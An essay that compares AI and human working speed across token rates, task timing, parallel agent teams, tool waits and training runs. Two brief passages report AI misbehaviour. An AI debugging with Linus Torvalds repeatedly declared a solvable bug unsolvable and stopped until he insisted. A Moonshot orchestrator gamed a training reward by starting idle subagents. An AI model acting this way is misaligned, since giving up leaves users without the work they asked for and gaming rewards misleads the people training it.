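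Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer-checked version of the proof has 17.4 million lines. At ten tokens per line, a single stream would need 38 days to write it out at 53 tokens a second, or less than three days at 750 tokens a second. Unless many copies share the writing, a proof of this size leaves a lot of serial work even after the main ideas are in place.

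### Counting words per minute

Comparing a model's thinking speed with a person's requires an estimate of how fast people think, and estimates vary more than tenfold. In 2023 Steinhardt used 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens a minute at four tokens for every three words. This is close to reading speed and matches a published estimate for silent thought in abbreviated phrases. The study behind that estimate also gave a rate of about 4,200 words a minute if each phrase counts as the full sentence it stands for. Yudkowsky and Soares assumed 200 words a minute in their calculation about Sable.

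| Assumed speed of human thought | Model at 53 tokens a second | Model at 103 | Model at 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words a minute | 12 times as fast | 23 times | 169 times |
| 380 words a minute | 6 times | 12 times | 90 times |
| 4,200 words a minute | 0.6 times | 1.1 times | 8 times |

By Steinhardt's preferred measure, GPT-4 ran at about human speed in April 2023. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a range from half to twenty times. Leading models had passed that median by late 2026. Steinhardt also thought an operator could reach 125 times human speed by paying five times as much for each unit of computation. The tiling rule behind that figure leaves out delays between chips, which become important well below that speed, but OpenAI's Ultrafast service reaches 90 times human speed by the same measure, using different hardware.

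In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil objected to comparing speeds in this way and recommended comparing total computation instead. Erdil estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Large language models in 2024 needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token, so hardware with the brain's capacity could run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which these models thought faster than people.

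Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, disagreed in the comments under the post. He seems to have had Steinhardt's 125-fold figure in mind, and argued that if it was right, AIs would think over a hundred times faster than people on the tasks that matter most for rapid AI progress, which are those limited by steps of thought that must happen in order. Another commenter similarly argued that faster serial thinking speeds up history, but more total thinking doesn't necessarily do so.

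Kokotajlo is right that latency matters, because a researcher who has to finish one idea before starting the next can't make up for slow thinking with a large total output from other people. But Erdil is right that a fast stream of tokens may contain little useful thought. GPT-3.5 wrote faster than GPT-4, but GPT-4 often finished difficult tasks sooner, and a calculator is faster than both at arithmetic. Another commenter pointed out that total computation is also a flawed measure, because it counts all the computation the brain does, while a machine might get the same result with much less.

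Comparing speeds in bits avoids some of the problems with counting words. According to Caltech, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister studied published data on activities such as writing, playing video games and solving Rubik's Cubes, and found that people think at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text contains about one bit per character, which works out to about four bits per token. At that rate, a model writing 53 tokens a second produces around 210 bits a second, 21 times the human figure. A model writing 750 tokens a second produces 300 times the human figure.

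The time it takes to finish a task is the measure that matters for both people and models. The amount of information produced is a poor measure of progress, because a model can produce 5,000 tokens going over the same mistake. It also misses useful work that is never put into words. People do a lot of this work, such as noticing that a proof looks wrong, and a model's hidden layers do some too.

### Timing the same task

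One commenter under Erdil's post suggested comparing speeds only on tasks that both people and AI can do, preferably the harder ones. By that standard, the commenter thought the models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people. But computers have sometimes been slower than people at tasks both could do. In 1997, a chess program on an ordinary computer could match the best players only with far more time to think, and Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion at normal speed.

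Mathematics competitions provide more recent examples. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five within the contestants' time limit, enough for gold.

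An AI can be much faster than people on the easier problems. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra correctly answers about half of the competition problems that would take a strong contestant 30 minutes. The calculation takes well under a second, so the model is at least 1,800 times faster on the problems it gets right. But the human times are rough estimates, and the model's speed doesn't help on the half it gets wrong.

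METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures human time more carefully. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks and had models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which amounts to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours because few of METR's tasks were long enough.

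The 14 hours in a 14-hour horizon are human working time, though people sometimes take them to be the model's. The model might finish such a task in one hour or in twenty. A growing horizon shows that models can do tasks that take people longer, but it doesn't directly measure how long the models take.

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin et al., 2024) compared human experts with the best AI agents of the day, such as one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at equal clock times on seven open-ended AI research problems. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

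The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than the experts could, but they gained less from additional time. Some commenters under Erdil's post described the same pattern in old chess programs, which did best in fast games because people gained more from having longer to think. *RE-Bench* used models from 2024, and the multi-day runs of 2026 show that newer models can make progress for much longer. The eight-hour crossover is therefore out of date, but the existence of a crossover is a more lasting result because it means that no single ratio describes how much faster a model is.

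Comparisons are much looser for the hardest problems. The HAWK attack took 60 hours, and experts had missed it for two years, but nobody knows how many hours they spent looking. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude took about eleven days to write a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so Claude had to turn existing ideas into a form a computer can check. A project led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began similar work in 2024 with five years of funding. Its goal for those five years was only to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s.

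Five years is about 166 times as long as eleven days, but this compares a large run of an AI system with a small group of people who had other duties. The ratio probably reflects the size of the effort more than the speed of any one line of thought.

People also need time to understand what a model has found. Claude developed its AES attack in a week, and two researchers at Anthropic then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not specialists in cryptography and had to learn much of it first. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because they could run it. A computer has checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves, since they "move only at biological speeds".

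## What many copies working in parallel can speed up

An operator who can't make one copy of a model faster can often run more copies. For a dinner with forty guests, forty copies could read all the replies at the same time, but they would help less with the cooking timetable, because each decision there limits the next. In published tests, teams of AI agents have finished broad searches up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, but they did much worse than a single agent on some planning tasks.

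### Problems that stay serial

In an easy Sudoku, the player can fill in many of the squares in any order. In a hard one, the squares depend on each other, so most of the work has to happen in sequence. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) note in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many easy puzzles can take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. They hypothesize that many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, need more steps in series as well as more parallel computation.

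Their definition uses threshold circuits, which theorists also use to study a single forward pass. A problem is parallel if these circuits can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input size, and a gate count that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Any other problem is inherently serial. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a parallel problem with a million inputs might take a few hundred rounds of simultaneous steps, while a serial one might take a million.

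Simple rules can produce a serial problem. Rule 110, a cellular automaton, starts with a row of black and white cells. Eight rules determine each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. A computer can work out all the cells in a row at once, but only once it has the previous row. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row. A general method for finding the millionth row without working through the earlier ones would therefore also let a computer skip steps in other calculations.

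Colliding bodies have the same property, because whether two billiard balls meet can depend on an earlier collision, which depended on one before that. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 how to build a computer out of colliding balls, so predicting where the balls end up is in general as hard as running a program.

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, gives an example closer to an agent's work, a list of instructions, some of which can make the computer skip later ones. To tell whether line 40 will run, you have to work through the lines before it. An agent using a computer has a similar problem, because its commands can change files without the change appearing on the screen. To know what the files now contain, it has to keep track of everything it has done.

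### How far the hypothesis reaches

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. It concerns the worst cases of a problem, and a parallel method may solve most of the cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough and easier to compute in parallel, although they prove that in some specially constructed decision problems even a nearly optimal choice is inherently serial. For problems that seem to need exponential computation, the total work matters more than the order of the steps. Sudoku on grids of any size is probably one of these problems, so it illustrates the idea of an inherently serial problem without strictly fitting the definition.

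Extra processors can also save some time on an inherently serial problem. The colour of a Rule 110 cell ten rows down depends on only 21 cells in the present row, so a computer with a table of 2^21 entries, about two million, could move ahead ten rows at a time. Moving ahead a hundred rows at a time would require a table of 2^201 entries, which nobody could build.

Copies can also guess the results of steps instead of waiting for them, but the number of copies needed doubles with each yes-or-no step. For a chain of ten such steps, 1,024 copies can each assume a different set of results and check all ten steps at the same time. One of them will have assumed the right set. A chain of forty steps would take about 1.1 trillion copies.

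The whole theory rests on the unproved assumption that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) have no efficient parallel solution. Most theorists believe this, mainly because decades of work have failed to produce fast parallel methods for problems such as Rule 110. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, had similar support until AI systems refuted it in October 2026. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't settle whether every polynomial-time problem has an efficient parallel solution, because it reduces the total work on a problem that probably can't be solved in polynomial time. That question still seems to be open in December 2026, but the refutation is a reason to be less confident that the answer is no.

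The hypothesis also has some experimental support. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which neural networks learned to control a simulated human body. A network with 8 layers did better than one with 4 layers that were each 16 times as wide. The test covered only one kind of task, so it doesn't show that the hypothesis holds for all reasoning.

### Repeating the whole task

Operators can use copies in three main ways: each copy can attempt the whole task, the copies can divide it into parts, or they can work on it together and share what they find. Independent attempts are the simplest to arrange. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

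chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If an attempt takes an hour, 60 copies working in parallel will probably have a solution after an hour. A single copy making one attempt after another would need 20 hours on average. Running 600 copies would make success almost certain, but they would still take an hour.

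The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose the 5% is an average over many problems, and the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest. Sixty attempts at each problem would then solve no more problems than one attempt. Real models fall between full independence and this case, since copies of the same model tend to miss the same things but can still handle the same problem differently. In the HAWK attack, for example, one copy made an idea work after another had rejected it.

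Sixty attempts also produce about 57 wrong answers, and somebody has to find the three right ones. That is easy for a computer program with good tests or a proof that a computer can check, but much harder for a business plan. Even a checker that accepts every right answer and only 5% of the wrong ones will accept about three of each, so an accepted answer has only about a 50% chance of being right.

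When there is no checker, the software can choose the most common answer. This works well if the model is usually right or if its mistakes are all different. But if 12 of the 60 copies make the same tempting mistake, they outvote the three that got the answer right, and adding more copies makes this outcome more certain.

Voting also tends to use tokens less efficiently than longer reasoning does. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck compared the two on four sets of mathematics problems, in results reproduced by Liu and colleagues. With the same total number of tokens, one longer chain of thought consistently beat a majority vote over shorter ones. On graduate-level science questions, Muennighoff and colleagues found that the gains from voting levelled off, while longer reasoning kept helping until the context window was full.

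However, the same number of tokens takes less time to write when it is split among parallel copies. At 53 tokens a second, a single chain of 64,000 tokens takes 20 minutes, while eight copies can write 8,000 tokens each in two and a half minutes. For somebody who needs an answer in three minutes, the alternative to a vote among the copies is a single short chain, and the vote is often more accurate.

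### Dividing the task

A coordinating agent, or orchestrator, can instead split a task into parts and give each part to a different copy. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the Chinese company's announcement of its January 2026 model, measures the result in critical steps:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the family's orchestrator takes 5 steps to divide the recipe search among three copies and 5 more to combine their findings. If the copies need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the total is 5 + 40 + 5, or 50 critical steps. One agent doing the whole search would take 62, so three agents are only 1.24 times as fast. If the orchestrator could divide the 40-step part equally among four copies, the total would drop to 22, and six agents would be 2.8 times as fast as one.

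Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents. Moonshot AI reports that in wide searches, where the model has to collect many separate pieces of information, using subagents cut the critical steps needed to reach a given score by a factor of 3 to 4.5 compared with a single agent. The saving grew as the target score rose. Clock time also fell by a factor of up to 4.5.

By Amdahl's law, a 4.5-fold speedup from 100 subagents means that about 21% of the original work stayed serial, assuming all the subagents were busy whenever they could be. Tripling the subagents to 300 would then raise the speedup only to 4.6. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a page about the later versions, still reports a speedup of about 4.5 with up to 300 subagents working at once, though it may be repeating the older measurement. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the page reports a smaller saving of about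 40% of the critical steps, but accuracy rose from 15.9% to 33.3%.

Models don't necessarily learn to divide work well on their own. During training, Moonshot AI found that the orchestrator often fell back on using a single agent, a failure the company calls serial collapse. Rewarding the orchestrator for starting subagents led it to start many without giving them useful work. The company therefore also rewarded subtasks that the subagents finished, and phased out both extra rewards so that by the end of training only the result was rewarded.

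*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The measure of time saved is the time all the steps would have taken one after another, divided by the time the run took. A team that does everything twice can score well on this measure, so the results reflect how busy the agents were more than how much sooner an answer arrived.

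### A search by 950 agents

The largest recent example of a wide task is Claude's search of DNA databases for unusual enzymes, which it carried out with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the result. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the search used about 950 agents and took 21 hours.

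In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a survey of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The agents looked at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and at the genes around them. Ordinary software can search such a database for features a biologist has listed in advance, but somebody has to look at the sequences to notice an unlisted one. Claude noticed an odd pattern of repeated DNA next to the genes for one family of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria.

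This kind of search is almost ideal for parallel work because an agent can examine one stretch of DNA without waiting for another agent's results. If all 950 agents worked for the full 21 hours, a single agent would have needed about 2.3 years of uninterrupted work to do the same work. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidates and later narrowed them to 20 for further study, which meant comparing candidates from different parts of the search.

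The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that an expert at the University of Copenhagen disputes the discovery's originality, saying it matched work the expert's team had been sharing with Claude. Whoever found the enzymes first, the search shows how much material a large team of agents can go through in a day, but not that they can understand it as quickly. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own experts did not know what the enzyme system does.

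### Gains and losses by type of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave both the same tools, instructions and total computation. In one type of team, the agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without a vote or a check. In another, an orchestrator divided the work and reviewed it. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

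| Task | One agent's score | Separate agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | about 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read a company's official filings while another followed news about regulation and a third looked at the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the same sources one at a time and often didn't examine any of them in enough depth.

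The Minecraft tasks required a series of actions in which later ones depended on earlier ones. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent did anything necessary, while the others used part of the budget on messages.

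Teams also tended to do only slightly better than a single agent, or worse, when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Averaged over all the tasks, using a team had almost zero effect. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

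The fixed budget makes this a fair test of whether a team uses the same resources better than a single agent. It is a less fair test of speed, because each agent in a team got fewer turns than the agent working alone, and an operator with plenty of idle chips could give every copy a full budget. The study also compared success rates rather than waiting times, and it used at most four agents and no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The losses on planning tasks may well have shrunk since then, but the reason for them remains, since a team can't start the second of two dependent steps sooner than one agent can.

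### Sharing what each copy finds

Copies can build on one another's discoveries only if they share their results. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) used agents to look for better theoretical designs of an exotic electronic state. Agents that shared their findings did better than isolated ones with the same instructions, tools and quota of work. The paper attributes this to searching broadly, combining different ideas, and continuing from one another's results.

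Its runs on one problem also show how team size affected the time:

| Agents sharing findings | Best score | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.06 | 8.4 |
| 18 | 10.56 | 2.0 |
| 48 | 10.76 | 1.0 |

The run with 18 agents took 36 agent-hours, and the run with 48 agents took 48. The larger team got slightly further in half the time, but did about a third more work. Each row is a single run, though, and another run with 18 agents on the same problem reached only 4.39 in 3.3 hours. Luck and differences in set-up could explain much of the pattern.

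How the agents share their results makes a large difference. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes three two-hour attempts to make a program run in as few steps of a simulated chip as possible. A single agent got it down to 1,333 steps for $39. A coordinator with 20 workers did slightly worse, reaching 1,366 steps for $82. When the same kind of team used better software for running the agents, it reached 1,127 steps for $60. The workers used a different model from the single agent, and each setup was run only once, but the result suggests that adding 20 agents can easily fail to improve the outcome.

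*AutoSwarm* (2026) found larger benefits on long command-line tasks, the kind of work on which orchestrated teams did worse in the study by Kim and colleagues. Its agents recorded their progress in a shared store, reviewed one another's contributions, and handed over work that others were waiting for. This raised the share of tasks completed by 10 to 15 percentage points with three models. Newer models and longer tasks may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

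Splitting up work can help even when one of the parts fails. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), agents tried to speed up a piece of software for AI chips. Three successive versions of the team attempted the same difficult change, and all failed for the same reason. The next version gave that change to one agent and forbade the other to work on it. The first agent established that the change was a dead end, while the other made twelve smaller improvements that raised the overall score by 44%. An earlier version had let the agent start a partner at any time, but it never did.

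### Waiting, messages and merging

A stage of parallel work lasts as long as its slowest part. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) measured this in a system that runs three agents at once to answer a student. On the standard service, each agent typically took about 3 seconds, but the stage took 4, or 37% longer. On a faster service with steadier response times, the difference was 27%. Larger teams are more likely to be delayed. If each agent has a 1% chance of getting badly stuck, the chance that at least one does is 3% in a team of three and 63% in a team of a hundred. An orchestrator can abandon slow agents and do without their results, or start replacements and wait for them to finish.

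Agents also spend time reading and writing messages. A team of 8 has 28 pairs that might need to talk to each other, and a team of 100 has 4,950. Frederick Brooks made this argument about human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for the same effect in teams of agents that build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again because the agents used more and more tokens on coordination. Tokens per agent don't measure time, so a team of twenty might still finish before a team of eight, but it would spend more of its effort on coordination.

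In tests by Kim and colleagues, teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Teams whose agents worked separately needed the fewest, and teams with both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents needed the most.

Sending every message through an orchestrator reduces the number of connections, but the orchestrator then has to read them all. If 950 agents each wrote a 2,000-token report, the reports would total 1.9 million tokens, nearly twice what fits in a leading model's context window. Other copies could merge the reports in groups of ten, then merge the results the same way, finishing in three rounds. At 100 tokens a second, a 2,000-token summary takes 20 seconds to write, so the writing in all three rounds would take a minute.

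The bigger problem with merging is that it loses information, since the final summary in this example is only about a thousandth as long as the original reports. Gao and colleagues scored their orchestrators on dividing work, assigning it and combining the results, and the orchestrators consistently scored lowest on combining. Reports can also conflict in ways that none of their writers could have noticed. For example, one copy may plan to bake the lasagne at five while another plans to bake the bread at the same time, and these plans conflict if the family has only one oven.

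## Delays from tools, experiments and training runs

Agents spend part of their time waiting for things outside the model, such as web pages, test programs and laboratory cultures. Faster token generation doesn't shorten that waiting. Waiting took up roughly a tenth of the time in one test on office work and about nine tenths in a test on machine-learning research. A single clinical trial can take years.

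### Where an agent's time goes

Most agents work in a loop. The model reasons, sends a request to a tool, waits for the result, reads it and reasons again. Suppose an agent is ordering groceries for dinner. It tells a browser to add ricotta to the basket, waits for the page to load, and reads that the shop has run out. It can't decide whether to try another shop or change the recipe until it has read the page, so the page load and the thinking both add to the total time.

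Most of these waits are short, but a few are very long. *SPORK* (2026) measured a median of 1.19 seconds for web tool calls on the BrowseComp search test, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about eight months of everyday work by 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools. An average request took 4.3 minutes, and tools took up more of that time than the model did.

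The share of time an agent spends waiting for tools varies with the kind of work. *JS$^2$* (2026) found almost no waiting in short programming exercises, where the agent's code runs almost instantly. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), agents repairing software spent 31% to 48% of the total time starting up, and after that they spent more time waiting for tests than for any other kind of command. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed ten kinds of agent in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. In five of them, tools and other software took at least about as much time as the model.

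| Work | Time spent outside the model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming exercises | 0.1% | *JS$^2$* |
| Tasks with business databases | 16% | *SPORK* |
| Questions that need a web search | 28–40% | *JS$^2$* |
| Hard web research (BrowseComp) | 37% | *SPORK* |
| Software repair, including start-up | 55–60% | *AgentCgroup* |
| Everyday coding | about 60% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Operating a desktop computer | over 70% | Chang and colleagues |
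| Machine-learning research | 90% | Chang and colleagues |

In other measurements, the model accounts for a larger share of the time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model took 71% to 98% of the time on every benchmark tested. The results differ partly because of the models and hardware used, since the same tools take a smaller share of the time when the model is slow. *JS$^2$* adds that on a busy service, much of the model's share is time spent waiting in a queue. As models get faster, tools will take up a larger share of the time even if the tools don't change.

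People cause the longest delays. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, 92% of the time passed while the agent waited for the developer's next message. Some developers left sessions open for days, but the figure was still 64% when the researchers capped each gap at one hour. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can now ask a question in Codex and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

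### What a fourteenfold speedup achieves

OpenAI's Ultrafast service is a good test of how much waiting remains, because it runs the same model as the standard service up to 14 times faster. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports that when Cerebras ran both versions on GDPval, a set of office tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, the tasks finished 5.6 times sooner. If generation really was 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law gives the share of the original time that it took:

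p = (1 − 1/5.6) / (1 − 1/14) ≈ 0.88

For a task that used to take an hour, that means 53 minutes of generation and 7 minutes of everything else. Ultrafast cuts the 53 minutes to just under 4, so the task takes about 11 minutes, most of which is no longer generation. Doubling the generation speed again would cut the total to about 9 minutes. Even infinitely fast generation would leave the 7 minutes, so the maximum speedup is about ninefold.

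OpenAI promises that generation is at most 14 times faster, so generation took at least 88% of the original time. If it was actually 10 times faster, generation took 91% of the original time and the maximum overall speedup is between 11 and 12. Cerebras, which sells the hardware, ran the test itself. It used medium reasoning effort, and higher effort would probably have produced more tokens per task and a larger speedup.

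The same hardware would help much less with everyday coding. The model accounts for 40% of the time developers in *TraceLab* wait for an answer, so making it 14 times faster would get them answers only 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and it expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day. That should work if the model's writing took up most of the night, but Ultrafast won't help much if the time was spent training a network.

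A model can also finish sooner by using fewer tokens and taking fewer actions. OpenAI estimates from simulations that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Astra also scored higher, at 72.6% against 65.7%. The two models write at similar speeds, so most of the time saved probably comes from the fewer tokens and actions. On another test, Mind2Web, Astra and a faster version of the Codex software together completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol had.

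Some delays are harder to avoid because each result determines what to try next. In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used an AI to debug a computer that kept starting up to a black screen. The graphics driver was treating a small piece of memory as free while the card's compression hardware was still writing to it. According to Torvalds's note in the Linux kernel log, finding this took 18 restarts and 24 patches that added debugging information. The fix was essentially one line, which rounded a number down instead of up.

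Torvalds doesn't say how long each restart took. If building and starting each new version took five minutes, the 18 rounds would have taken an hour and a half even if the AI had thought infinitely fast. A better guess about where to look would have meant fewer rounds. The AI also declared the problem unsolvable several times and suggested writing a report instead, and it continued only because Torvalds insisted.

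Engineers can speed up the tools too. Chang and colleagues found that repeated queries made up 67% of the searches in one commercial service, so the operator could store the answers and skip many of the calls. In their test, this cut total search time by 19%. Linux Magazine's *AI Fixes Linux Bottlenecks Using “Hideous” Code* describes a developer who used a language model to make the Linux build process run more work in parallel. The build got faster, though the developer had to rewrite much of the code.

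### Why training runs take months

An agent that does AI research has to wait for networks to train. If experiments take 90% of its time, as Chang and colleagues measured, even instant thinking would shorten the work by only 10%. Those experiments lasted hours at most, but training a leading model takes months.

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, calculate how every weight should change to improve its predictions, and update the weights. The next step starts from the new weights, so the steps have to run in order. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, so training on the same amount of text takes fewer steps.

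A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change, but the benefit shrinks once the estimate is already good. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use this approximation:

progress per step = largest possible progress / (1 + b_noise/b)

Here b is the batch size in tokens, and b_noise is the critical batch size, at which returns start to diminish sharply. A batch of that size achieves half the largest possible progress. A batch ten times larger achieves 91% of it, so ten times as many chips make training only 1.8 times faster.

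Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the critical batch size grows during training, so they started with small batches and enlarged them later. With this method, a model with a billion weights reached a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the critical batch size depends mostly on the amount of training text and hardly at all on model size. Developers who train on more text can therefore use more chips for each step.

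Each training step also takes a minimum amount of time. A signal has to pass through all the layers and back, which takes four matrix multiplications per layer in the simplified network that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse. They allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication, including communication between chips. With 100 layers, a step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Training on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million requires 5 million steps, so the run would take at least five hours.

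Real runs take hundreds of times longer than that, so delays between chips don't explain why they last for months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote in 2024 that these delays were much too small to matter at the time. They expected moving data between chips to become a problem first, and to start wasting much of the chips' capacity in three-month runs above about 10^28 operations. They expected leading runs to reach that size around 2027. At about 10^31 operations, even unlimited chips could not finish a run in three months.

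The more immediate reason is that chips are expensive. A developer with a fixed number of chips can get a better model by training for longer, but a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* calculates when waiting becomes the better choice. If the value of a month's computation grows at a steady rate g, the best length for a run that must finish by a given date is 1/g. Counting only hardware improvements of about 28% a year gives a length of 3.55 years.

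Training methods improve much faster than hardware. Epoch AI's later estimate assumes that better methods make training three times more efficient each year, while better hardware provides 1.35 times as much computation for the same money. As continuous rates, these are 1.10 and 0.30 a year, which add up to 1.40. The reciprocal is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, and Epoch's uncertainty range is 6 to 14 months.

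Epoch also found that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach this limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. In a comment under *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an Epoch researcher said recent large runs took up to 90 days, citing Llama 3, from 2024, as an example. Two more years of the same growth would bring that to about six months. This is only a rough guide to late 2026, because companies seldom publish the length of their latest runs.

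### Training on long tasks

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the behaviour that led to success is made more likely. To learn a day-long task this way, the model must attempt day-long tasks, and extra chips can't shorten a single attempt much.

A common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Training on that task can't start until every attempt has finished. In an example from *Pacemaker* (2026), seven of eight attempts finished within 148 seconds, and the eighth took 470. The training step needed 64 of these groups of eight. Three quarters of the groups were ready after 314 seconds, but the rest took another 187, more than a third of the total time.

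Longer attempts increase the share of training time spent generating them. In *Libra* (2026), increasing the length of an attempt from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens made generation take 95 times as long, going from 30 seconds to 47 minutes. Updating the weights took only 3.9 times as long, because the chips can process the finished text in parallel. In *PEARL* (2026), a small model learning to repair software spent 82% of the training time generating attempts, even with four times as many chips generating them as updating the weights.

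Suppose each attempt takes eight hours and the model needs 500 updates. If every update must wait for new attempts, training takes at least 167 days. Developers can avoid most of the waiting by updating the model on groups of attempts that have finished while others continue, as *MOLT* (2026) describes. But if the model is updated every ten minutes, the version that started an eight-hour attempt is 48 updates old when the attempt ends. MOLT can switch an attempt to the new weights partway through, so one attempt may include work from several versions of the model. Developers have to limit or correct for this mismatch, because attempts from older versions are less reliable for working out how to change the current model.

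### Cells, patients and chips

Waits are much longer in biology. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double about every 20 minutes in good conditions, so one cell can become a billion in ten hours. Human cells in a laboratory often take about a day to double, so the same growth takes about a month. A researcher studying how a gene affects an animal in old age has to wait for the animal to reach that age.

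Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how little of a fast medical project can be design work. The company settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose in March, the main trial began in July, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Authorisation came 342 days after the genome was published, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time.

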